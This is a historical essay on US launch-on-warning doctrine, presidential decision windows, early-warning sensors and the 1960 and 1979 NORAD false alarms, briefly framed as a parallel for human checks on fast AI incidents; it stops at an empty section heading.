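# Launch on warning, nuclear false alarms and human checks on fast AI incidents

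## Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves for a decision

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked towards this ability during the Cold War. The United States still has the option, and Russia appears to as well. A missile fired from the interior of one country takes about thirty minutes to reach the other, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten or fewer. In that time, officers must detect an apparent attack, judge whether it is real, reach the head of state, get a decision and send it to the crews. Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening several times, most famously in November 1979 and September 1983, and no launch followed. Operators of AI systems face a related problem, because these systems can do harm faster than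 the people responsible for them can follow.

### Why anyone would launch before the attack lands

The case for launching early starts with American intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are kept in underground silos at fixed sites. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, explains why these missiles create a time pressure that other weapons mostly do not. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases if the warning comes early enough. The United States can detect a strike heading for the silos but cannot move the missiles out of the way, so it must either launch them before the strike arrives or risk losing them.

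Command posts are the other weak point, and some analysts consider them the more serious one. An attacker who kills the leadership, or cuts its links to the forces, may prevent retaliation without hitting most of the weapons. Strategists call this decapitation. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and the best-known critic of launch on warning, argued that neither side in the Cold War could risk absorbing an attack before responding, because both command systems were too fragile (Blair, 2014).

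The option is also useful in peacetime, because an attacker who hopes to destroy the silos must consider that they may be empty when the warheads arrive. Chambers and colleagues count this as a real contribution to deterrence. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress on where to put a new ICBM, adds that relying on early launch from existing silos would cost billions of dollars, compared with tens of billions for the alternatives. It also cautions that waiting might not provide better information, since even a small attack would disrupt communications so badly that the sensor data from the first few minutes could remain the most complete available for a long time.

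### What the terms mean

Riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating with whatever survives. Launch under attack is the official US term for launching after officers have confirmed an attack but before it has destroyed the US missiles. It is close to launch on warning, and many writers treat the two as the same.

Usage varied even within the US military. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" only for a delayed response, in which commanders would wait for confirmation of an attack but not for evidence of massive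 destruction. The Archive uses the term more broadly in describing a 1958 State Department memo, applying it to a case in which bombs are already falling on British and American territory. Chambers and colleagues avoided both phrases because of their unwanted associations and wrote "employ before destruction" instead.

The dispute over terms obscures the question of how much evidence a launch requires. A rule that permits launch on the first credible sensor report differs greatly from one that requires confirmation, even if both allow missiles to be launched before impact.

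### Satellites, radar and dual phenomenology

Infrared satellites give the earliest warning. They detect the heat of a missile's booster motor, which burns for some minutes after launch, and report almost at once how many missiles were launched, of what type and from roughly where. A few more minutes of tracking roughly show the targets. Radars detect the missiles later, because a missile from the other side of the world has to climb into their field of view. The Office of Technology Assessment puts detection by radars near the United States at about 15 minutes after launch, when they can predict which missile fields and cities the warheads will hit.

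The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports how much warning time each system provided. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of large radars from the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes. Satellites introduced in the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes. Radars that watched for submarine launches off the coast gave only three to seven minutes.

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor relying on different physics must both report an attack before officers treat it as real. The sensors are usually infrared satellites and radar. The reasoning is that whatever fools one kind will seldom fool the other. In October 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but an infrared detector would have found no booster plume.

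Suppose each of the two kinds of sensor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a plausible false attack on a given day. If the faults were independent, the chance of both doing so on the same day would be one in a million. This calculation does not hold for a single fault in a system that handles data from both sensors, such as the computer that combines the data for display. Requiring both sensors to agree also takes time, because the radar evidence may not arrive until halfway through the missiles' flight.

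### The clock for an ICBM

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline. Its scenario is a Russian ICBM attack in which the first warheads hit after 27 to 30 minutes. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that receives the warning data, shares the early work with Strategic Command, SAC's successor.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
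| 0 | Russian missiles leave the ground |
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the plumes and send the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and the likely deaths, and recommends one |
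| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option, and the Pentagon war room checks his or her identity by code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews authenticate the order, set the targets and transmit the launch signals |
| 22–27 | The ICBMs leave their silos |
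| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Of the 27 minutes until the earliest impact, about ten pass before the president can start deciding and another ten pass after the decision, which leaves about seven minutes to decide. The last American missile leaves at minute 27, just as the first Russian warhead may land, so there is almost no slack at the end.

The briefing takes place at minute 9 or 10, but the radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, so a president could spend most of the seven minutes considering an attack that only the satellites had reported. Blair lists the defense secretary, the secretary of state and others as participants on the call, but notes that they sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. He adds that they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

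In the same timeline, the submarines begin to fire at minute 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have started to land, because nothing forces them to fire earlier. The deadline at minute 17 exists because of the missiles in silos and a command system that may not survive the first explosions.

### The clock for a submarine near the coast

A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from close by removes most of this time. The Office of Technology Assessment gives flight times of 5 to 10 minutes to coastal targets such as Washington and 8 to 15 minutes to the central United States. Under Blair's procedure, a ten-minute flight to Washington would leave the president no time to decide, because the warhead would arrive as the briefing ended. A 15-minute flight would leave five minutes after the briefing. Stating the choice, proving identity and sending the order would take up to three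 of those, leaving about two for the decision.

The 1981 study works through such an attack, with submarine missiles aimed at Washington and ICBMs at the silos, all launched together.

- At minute 0 the satellites detect both kinds of launch, and the command posts try to open a line to the president.
- By minute 5 the satellites and the coastal radars agree that Washington is a target, with impact expected at minute 10. The two-sensor rule gives little trouble here, because the missiles rise within range of the coastal radars.
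- In one version the command posts reach the president only at this point. Washington is destroyed soon after, nobody can establish a successor in time, and the missiles stay in their silos.
- In the other version peacetime procedures have already put the president on the line by minute 5. He chooses a response and authorises it on condition that Washington is destroyed. Detonation detectors confirm this at minute 12, an airborne command post carries out his instruction at about minute 15, and the ICBM warheads strike empty silos at minute 30.

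In this case, time runs out when the president is killed or can no longer be reached. The silos still have until nearly minute 30, because the study assumes that Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate or numerous enough to be the main threat to them. Separating the decision from the launch could therefore gain time. In the more drastic versions the study considers, the crew of a surviving command post would hold launch authority, or the president would settle the responses in advance and others would execute them unless he intervened. The study also mentions accepting the loss of the silo missiles in such a case. Each option has a drawback, and the study leaves the choice to political leaders.

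### Why the published windows differ

Published figures for the president's decision time range from two to twelve minutes. They do not all measure the same thing, though writers often quote them as if they did.

Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, puts the decision time at three to seven minutes in a memoir passage reproduced by the National Security Archive. The passage describes the night in November 1979 when Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call about a Soviet attack. Gates does not explain how he got the figure. His upper value matches the seven minutes in Blair's ICBM timeline, and the full range matches the warning time that coastal radars gave of a submarine launch. The match with the radar warning may be a coincidence, but in Blair's account in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential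 Nuclear Launch Authority*, which is based on a conversation with Brzezinski, the first call reported submarine missiles.

"Six minutes" has at least two meanings. In that 2018 article, Blair uses it for the time the president has to deliberate. In some high-threat situations, the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, after which the president may have to decide in six minutes or less. Annie Jacobsen uses it the same way in her book, which is discussed in New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch*. But the bookseller Indigo's page for *The Six Minute War*, which quotes Ronald Reagan's complaint about having "six minutes to decide", links the number to the flight time from Soviet submarines off Cape Hatteras to the White House. If the whole flight takes six minutes, there is almost no time to deliberate.

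The longer estimates are for ICBMs. Blair told The Japan Times that a president would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles. Andrew Brown, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, quotes "at most twelve minutes" from a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero. Jeffrey Lewis, also writing for NTI, estimates two or three minutes at best for the same thirty-minute flight.

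Changing one entry at a time in Blair's 2019 clock can reproduce most of these numbers. The sums in the last column are a reconstruction based on first impact at minute 27, and the authors may have calculated their figures differently.

| Window | Source | Attack assumed | What would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 minutes | Lewis | ICBMs, 30 minutes | Deliberation starts only after radar confirmation at minute 15 and ends at about 17 |
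| 3–7 minutes | Gates | Not stated | The ICBM clock at the upper end, a submarine attack at the lower |
| 6 minutes or less | Blair, 2018 | "High-threat situations" | A briefing cut to 30 seconds and an early deadline |
| 7 minutes | Blair, 2019 | ICBMs, 27–30 minutes | From the briefing at minute 10 to the choice at minute 17 |
| At most 10 | The Japan Times, quoting Blair | ICBMs, 30 minutes or less | From minute 10 to 20, leaving seven minutes for the missiles to get clear |
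| At most 12 | Brown, quoting Global Zero | ICBMs, under 30 minutes | From minute 10 to 22, leaving five minutes to launch |

Much of the spread among the ICBM figures thus comes from different estimates of how long the launch itself takes, and public sources do not settle which is right. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive summarises, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles had reached high altitude. Blair wrote in 2018 that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order, yet his 2019 timeline allows nearly ten minutes from the president's choice to the last launch.

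The two- or three-minute figure depends on the evidence required. If the president waits for radar to confirm the attack, that second type of sensor evidence, known as dual phenomenology, takes up most of the available time by itself.

### Two ways to be wrong

A leader facing a warning can err by launching on a false alarm or by failing to answer a real attack. With a fixed amount of evidence, requiring stricter proof makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that past a certain point, technical improvements involve the same tradeoff.

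Shortening the window makes both a mistaken launch and a failure to decide in time more likely, because it leaves less evidence and less time to use it. Radar data may not have arrived, and analysts have fewer minutes to find a fault or to ask whether an attack makes sense given the state of the world. Staff may also fail to reach the president, or he may doubt the assessment and still be hesitating when the warheads land. Attempts to prevent a late decision can make a mistaken launch more likely. Blair reports that Strategic Command now tries to start the emergency procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. This gives the president more time, but it means calling him on weaker evidence.

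Electronic faults tend to be random, so they seldom resemble a convincing attack. People can make highly structured mistakes, but they are also good at correcting errors if they have time. The 1981 study therefore judged the danger greatest when a person's structured mistake enters a machine that cannot correct it, such as when someone loads the wrong tape into a computer and so starts a simulated attack. It concluded that no one could set a limit on the probability of such an event.

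Experts disagree about how likely a mistaken launch is. Chambers and colleagues think the US is extremely unlikely to launch a massive strike in response to nothing, because officers identified every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision, and because a president can always wait, since submarines would survive to retaliate. They worry more about a hurried misjudgement during a real war. US and Russian generals quoted in Common Dreams (2015) say that human and technical errors become more likely in periods of tension, when there is also less time to decide.

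Blair accepts that submarines can wait for months, but he objects that the people and communications links needed to command them may not survive, and that the procedure pushes a president towards launching, whatever the formal policy is. He cites General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the military had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". President Obama later directed the Pentagon to reduce its reliance on launch on warning, but Blair wrote in 2018 that nuclear exercises still put the president under pressure to authorise retaliation quickly.

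## How launch on warning entered United States war plans, 1960–1979

### Fifteen minutes of radar warning

At first the main use of missile warning was to save the bombers. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study by Ray, traces the warning system to June 1955, when planners asked for three northern radar stations that could track Soviet ICBMs and predict where they would land. The Air Force dropped the plan because it would cost about $1.3 billion. It revived the plan within weeks of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Planners expected a Soviet missile to fly for 33 to 46 minutes and the radars to give 15 to 37 minutes' notice. They based their plans on 15 minutes.

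SAC kept half its bombers ready to take off on fifteen minutes' warning, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified Top Secret history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975). Bombers could also be called back. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) explains that under Positive Control, a procedure President Eisenhower approved in 1958, they would fly to holding points near Soviet territory and wait for an order to attack or return. A false alarm would therefore waste fuel but do little other harm, as long as Soviet commanders did not misinterpret the take-off.

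In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, told President Eisenhower that infrared detection of a Soviet launch could give enough time to fire American missiles before the attack destroyed them. But in July 1960 the Planning Board of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, doubted that American doctrine would permit launching "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. It put more trust in the Bomb Alarm System, a network of optical sensors that detected nuclear explosions.

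The first liquid-fuelled missiles were also an obstacle, because they took up to 15 minutes to launch, which was all the warning that radar gave. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, nevertheless wrote to Senator John Stennis in November 1961 that in 15 minutes officers could assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order and launch every alert bomber, every Atlas E missile and a third of the Atlas Ds. Burr doubts this, because crews could not launch an Atlas quickly unless they had already fuelled it. The Minuteman used solid fuel, which removed the fuelling delay. In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force, Eugene Zuckert, told Kennedy that the first twenty Minutemen, once on normal alert, could all launch within thirty seconds.

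Although McNamara had described launch on warning to Stennis, he apparently did not want it. He was furious, by one witness's later account, when General Bernard Schriever argued that an infrared satellite project called MIDAS would make it possible. McNamara told Schriever that the country "would never launch on warning" while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS, on the grounds that it cost too much, duplicated other systems and mattered less now that the silos were hardened.

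### The Moon echo of October 1960

The Thule station began limited operation on 1 October 1960 with four fixed antennas, each larger than a football field. Each antenna swept two fans of radar energy across the Arctic sky. Computers used the range, direction and speed of any object that crossed the fans to calculate its path and landing area. On 5 October, echoes from the Moon appeared in one of the fans and were mistaken for a possible missile attack.

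The Moon is about eighty times farther away than the radar's estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles. A radar measures distance by timing the echo, and an echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the transmitter has sent out more pulses, and if the receiver matches the echo to one of those, the object appears much closer than it is. This probably happened at Thule. Engineers had little experience of the problem. DDR&E (1961), the Pentagon's research directorate, noted the following April that getting a radar echo from the Moon had been a remarkable achievement only a few years before, but that such echoes were now numerous and powerful.

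Wainstein and colleagues write that the computers predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the warning as false. A real attack would have produced such predictions. Time's *Television Actuals* describes a broadcast re-creation of the night in which more than a hundred objects appeared on NORAD's screens, none with a point of origin. In the re-creation, staff were thinking of telephoning Washington to advise retaliation before the NORAD commander decided that it was not an attack. The telephone detail comes from a television programme, but both accounts include the missing impact points. Investigators later confirmed that the Moon had caused the alarm, and the operators improved the station's gating, which filters out unwanted signals such as the aurora.

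Many retellings include a figure for how certain the warning was. Wright (2015), for example, writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". This figure remains unconfirmed. Wainstein and colleagues don't mention it in their account of the alarm, and Ray's figure of 99 per cent is the planned chance that the radars would detect a real ICBM raid. A display at NORAD may have shown a very high threat reading that the historians left out. But the computer could not predict where a single warhead would land, so there was little basis for near-certainty, and neither command acted as if it believed the warning.

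Ray's chronology also lists reasons the station was prone to such a mistake. Contractors still had to calibrate and test the equipment, and the Air Force did not declare the station manually operable until 31 December, or automatically operable until 30 January 1961. Thule also lacked a tracking radar, a second type of antenna that could follow a single object and so reduce false alarms. Budget limits had removed the trackers from the first phase of construction. Work on Thule's tracker began that October and ended in July 1961.

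### False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis

Much less is known about the alarms of October 1962. The National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, states that false warnings occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis, that some involved NORAD, and that they stayed virtually unknown for many years. It gives no times, sensors or causes, so readers cannot judge from this account how close any of them came to producing an order. It also says historians do not yet know whether significant incidents followed in the rest of the 1960s. The shortage of known alarms from those years is therefore weak evidence that the system worked well.

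The documents do show why a false warning that month would have been dangerous. BMEWS faced north, so it would have missed missiles fired from Cuba. SAC was also putting its first Minutemen into silos in Montana. Zuckert assured Kennedy that special safety conditions meant a launch would take hours, but the National Security Archive (2019) reports that crews could have fired the missiles immediately. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that SAC and contractor staff appeared to have improvised safety procedures.

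### How satellites doubled the warning

Two systems followed the BMEWS radars. The first was an over-the-horizon system that became operational in 1968. It bounced radio signals between the upper atmosphere and the ground, from transmitters on one side of the Soviet Union and China to receivers on the other. A rising missile disturbed the signals, and the receivers could detect the disturbance within five to seven minutes of launch. In 1966 and 1967, before it became operational, the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches. But it also raised false alarms. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an NSC analyst, told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that half of its initial reports were false.

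The second was the Defense Support Program (DSP), the infrared satellites that grew out of MIDAS. Its development was long and troubled. Richelson (2013) has collected papers on early doubts that satellites could detect missiles at all and on faults in some of the first DSP satellites. The first operational satellite went into orbit in 1971. Wainstein and colleagues estimated that DSP would give perhaps 27 minutes' warning of a polar ICBM attack, within the Archive's range of 25 to 30.

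The extra minutes mattered because launching also took time, though studies from the period disagreed about how much. The seven-minute estimate came from a 1975 report by Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. An analysis by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes, with four to decode and transmit the command and 11 for the launch crews to receive, authenticate and execute it. The company's analysts called this delay "the most surprising". The Air Force had lengthened the crews' share from six minutes so that no crew would launch before all were ready. Bruce Blair, who served as a launch officer in those years, told the Archive that the launch took three minutes at most and that the longer figure might date from the late 1960s.

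Subtracting the two longer estimates from the warning time gives the minutes left for assessing the warning, reaching the president and deciding:

| Source of warning | Warning time | Left if launch takes 7 minutes | Left if launch takes 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMEWS radars | About 15 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| DSP satellites | 25–30 minutes | 18–23 | 10–15 |

On the slower estimate, launch on warning was impossible with radar alone, but satellites made it feasible. On the faster estimate, it was barely possible with radar alone, and satellites gave it a fairly comfortable margin, at least against ICBMs. These calculations leave out any wait for radar to confirm satellite detections.

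DSP was also expected to provide evidence of the size and aim of an attack, which Wainstein and colleagues consider its chief attraction, ahead of the added time. Exercises had shown that leaders relying on the older systems would have to decide with little more than a rough count of warheads and an estimate of when and where they would land. Under the war plan, they had to choose whether to strike only nuclear forces or also other military targets or cities, and whether to spare Moscow or China.

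### A capability before a policy

Military planners favored launch on warning before civilian leaders did. In 1968 SAC worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching while Soviet ICBMs were on their way. According to an internal SAC history, the planners concluded that a "fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable". They expected the objections to fade as warning improved and the procedure for reaching a presidential decision became more streamlined. They also listed what else would have to change, including safety rules and crew checklists.

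A year later, launch on warning had support in Congress from people who wanted fewer weapons. Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of anti-missile defences suggested it as another way to protect the silos. The White House wanted to dismiss the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible", and Lynn supplied the false-report rates to help it do so. His briefing also included an estimate that the new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, which could help supporters of launch on warning.

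American diplomats were meanwhile telling the Soviet Union that launch on warning was a bad idea. At the arms talks in the spring of 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let a government launch its silo-based missiles before an attack landed. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, asked whether anyone should fire missiles on the "possibly fallible reading of signals", and later quoted the defense secretary's hope that no administration would adopt such a strategy. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer there, was annoyed and told an American general that a military man should know the answer. He later suggested that US military manuals assumed launch on warning.

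Ogarkov's claim had some basis. Blair recalls practising launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, and says that the whole force and its command system were geared to that timing. The United States thus had trained crews and a working procedure several years before its war plan included the option.

### The argument inside the government

Supporters of launch on warning worried first that a Soviet strike could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. By 1971 the agencies around Kissinger agreed that Soviet missiles with several accurate warheads each could eventually do this. The Defense Department expected it by the middle of the decade, while the intelligence agencies expected it later. Paul Nitze, a veteran Cold War strategist, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but he conceded in 1970 that vulnerable silos might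 force the country into it.

Builder and his colleagues at RAND accepted that the problem was real but thought fears of a disarming strike were exaggerated. They argued that the survival of the ICBMs was not important enough to justify a commitment to launch on warning. Some later work supports them. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of the silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. Officials in the 1970s did not have those results and had to plan using estimates of Soviet missile accuracy.

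Under the deterrence argument, the ability to launch on warning could discourage an attack without being used. Harold Brown, then president of Caltech and a member of the arms-talks delegation, told Kissinger in 1970 that being able to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". He wanted the capability but not necessarily a doctrine committing the country to use it. Builder's group reached a similar position and advised against announcing the policy. At an NSC meeting in December 1975, Kissinger and Pentagon officials also preferred to leave Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was no disadvantage to look irrational. The Air Force planned to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning, but Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled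 the demonstration.

Critics replied that the same uncertainty would do harm in a crisis. K. Wayne Smith, an NSC official who commented on Brown's letter, thought it could encourage either side to act too soon. A leader who believes that the enemy will launch at the first alarm has a reason to strike first, and to keep his own missiles ready to launch more quickly. Under President Carter, State Department intelligence analysts reported that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. This does not prove that American policy caused the Soviet change, and the missile historian Pavel Podvig thinks the relevant equipment may not have arrived until the early 1980s.

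The two sides also disagreed about false alarms. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of a false alarm in any one system "negligible", and the chance of matching alarms from two systems that measured different phenomena "infinitesimal". The first claim is hard to reconcile with Lynn's figures, even for the satellite. The second is more plausible, but only if the two systems do not share a fault. In 1970 a Pentagon review, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, had gone further than either side, warning that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was in progress without confirmed nuclear explosions.

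Fred Iklé, who directed the arms control agency, told the December 1975 meeting that launch on warning was "accident prone". Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. Those arrangements would guard against a launch by a rogue or confused officer, but not against a president giving a valid order in response to a false warning.

### Into the war plan

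During the Carter administration's review of nuclear strategy in 1977 and 1978, Defense Department analysts found in a June 1978 study that launch under attack already appeared to be an "operational" capability and might strengthen deterrence, but they rejected it as a substitute for modernising the ICBMs. Relying on it would require the president and every potential successor to know the warning systems thoroughly, and authority would have to pass within minutes to a briefed survivor if communications with the president failed. The analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter ...".

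A separate targeting study, directed by the Pentagon official Leon Sloss, repeated the objection that the president should not face a "use or lose" choice when he had alternatives. It still recommended a special option that would use only ICBMs and try to limit civilian deaths. Brown, by now defense secretary, accepted this as a way to strengthen deterrence until the missiles became less vulnerable. He instructed that the option be ready in 1981 or 1982 but stay out of the war plan until it fitted the rest of the planning.

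The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US nuclear war plan, included a launch-under-attack option for Minuteman missiles alone in the version that took effect on 1 October 1979. This was earlier than planned, and the declassified papers contain no explanation for the change.

William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, read the new plan that autumn and asked for the option to be removed. He objected that the available sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that Soviet missiles were heading for American silos. He also argued that the strike would achieve little, because its targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty and some conventional military sites, yet it could still provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, he added, explosions from the first strike would destroy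 many of the warheads arriving in the second, an effect known as fratricide.

According to the Archive, the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk. A few weeks later, in November 1979, NORAD computers wrongly showed a Soviet attack, and satellites and other sensors helped establish that there was none. The episode partly answers Odom's first objection, since the sensors worked, though they were correcting a false alarm from another part of the warning system. It doesn't address his complaints about the targets and fratricide, and the Sloss study had itself recommended a broader set of targets than the one Odom found in the plan.

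Planners expanded the option during the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles, after SAC persuaded Brown that ICBMs alone could not meet the war plan's objectives. The Planning Board of 1960 had wanted reports of actual explosions before a launch, but the Joint Chiefs' definition of launch under attack required only a warning. Blair argues that safeguards such as confirmation of an attack weakened once the option was part of war planning.

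The plan might not have worked. In mid-1981 the Pentagon examined an attack that began with submarine missiles while American forces were on high alert. The missiles would strike command and communications 3.5 minutes after the first one broke the surface. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time, and the Pentagon rated the chance of an assured launch as "extremely low". President Reagan's directive on nuclear policy that year stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about how it might respond.

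## The test data that looked like a Soviet attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, less than six weeks after launch under attack entered the war plan, the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The missiles were part of a computer test. Officers worked this out within minutes by checking the display against sensor data and conferring by telephone, and nobody brought the president into the calls. Declassified records allow a fairly close reconstruction, though they cast doubt on several details in most retellings.

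### The three conference calls

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the system (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three kinds of emergency call. The calls linked four command posts: NORAD's in Cheyenne Mountain, SAC's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

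| Conference | Who joins | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Whether the data point to a threat to North America; the NORAD commander's judgement ends the call |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What the threat is, and which first steps will help the forces survive |
| Missile attack | All the senior leaders, including the president | How to respond, including any order to use nuclear weapons |

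Either the Pentagon centre or NORAD could start a missile display conference. These calls were routine, with more than 1,600 in 1979, most of them about harmless signals or sensor adjustments. A threat assessment conference was meant to follow if NORAD's commander saw a possible threat. On 9 November, however, the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon centre called one while NORAD was still starting its own checks. When the senators reported in October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

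The second call included the White House but not the president. During a threat assessment conference in June 1978, the Pentagon connected the White House switchboard in the same minute that the call began, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item*. A computer mistake at a radar had triggered the call. That radar would detect an attack only near the end of the missiles' flight, and sensors earlier in the sequence should have reported a real attack first. The call lasted seven minutes, although Odom thought for this reason that a real attack was very unlikely from the outset.

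A conference about real missiles could be just as short. On the evening of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the predicted landing zone of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference at 9.32 p.m. and ended it five minutes later, after the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that he had joined within a minute, that SAC had changed its readiness at 9.30, before the conference began, and that the president's airborne command post had started rolling at 9.32.

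So the forces could start to react before senior officers had discussed anything. Hart and Goldwater defended this, arguing that SAC's commander needed authority to prepare bombers on his own because bombers have only a few minutes to escape a strike. They added that sending the bombers to attack would take many further steps under senior civilian and military control.

### Six minutes on 9 November

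Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave the main account of the November alarm in a Top Secret memorandum to President Carter. Odom forwarded the memorandum to Brzezinski on 21 November, remarking in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that it added very little to the note Brzezinski had already sent the president.

According to Brown, a test scenario of an attack had accidentally entered NORAD's automated missile warning display. As designed, the computers then automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid.

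The display was convincing because someone had designed it to look like a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment warned about this kind of structured mistake two years later. The warning also appeared at several command posts at once, so it did not look like a local fault. But their agreement was weak evidence of an attack, because NORAD was sending the same false data to all of them.

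Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and in the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that could not have occurred in a real mass attack. Staff at NORAD began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, and Brown wrote that a missile attack conference was therefore unnecessary.

Other accounts give slightly different figures. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data was transmitted for three minutes, and that NORAD expressed confidence that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data appeared. The National Security Archive's March 2020 posting also gives eight minutes, and puts the total at 1,400 missiles. Brown's figure of more than 200 counts only submarine missiles. The two times may also measure different things, such as the conference's conclusion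 and NORAD's formal assessment.

The difference matters more for a submarine attack than for ICBMs. In Blair's ICBM timeline, officers would have settled the matter before the president's briefing under either figure. But if the 200 submarine missiles on the display had been real, the first might have landed on Washington while officers were still assessing the warning. The doubts in the first minute mattered at least as much as the formal finding, because they gave officers a reason to hold back before they could be certain.

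### Why the sensors could contradict the display

Brown identified two main contradictions. The DSP infrared satellites showed none of the launches that appeared on NORAD's display, although the satellites and their communications links were working normally. The radars were also working, and they detected no submarine-launched missiles.

The sensors could provide this evidence because the test data had entered the computers that process and display their reports, downstream of the sensors themselves. A simulated launch in those computers produces no heat for a satellite to detect and no object for a radar to track. The mistake would have been much harder to expose if the false data had come from the sensors' own stations.

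SAC and the Pentagon could also check some of the sensors without going through NORAD. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and a new type of coastal radar, Pave Paws, sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD also sent the posts its own analysis, so each duty officer could compare two displays of a submarine attack. The senators were describing the system in 1980, and one Pave Paws station was still being tested that March. But Brown's memorandum credits "direct paths" from the sensors with exposing the anomalies, so a similar arrangement must have existed in November 1979.

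The arrangement had a gap because the northern BMEWS radars for detecting ICBMs reported only to NORAD. If the scenario had contained only ICBMs, and the satellite link to SAC had failed at the same time, SAC officers would have had to ask NORAD whether its own display was right.

### What the alarm set in motion

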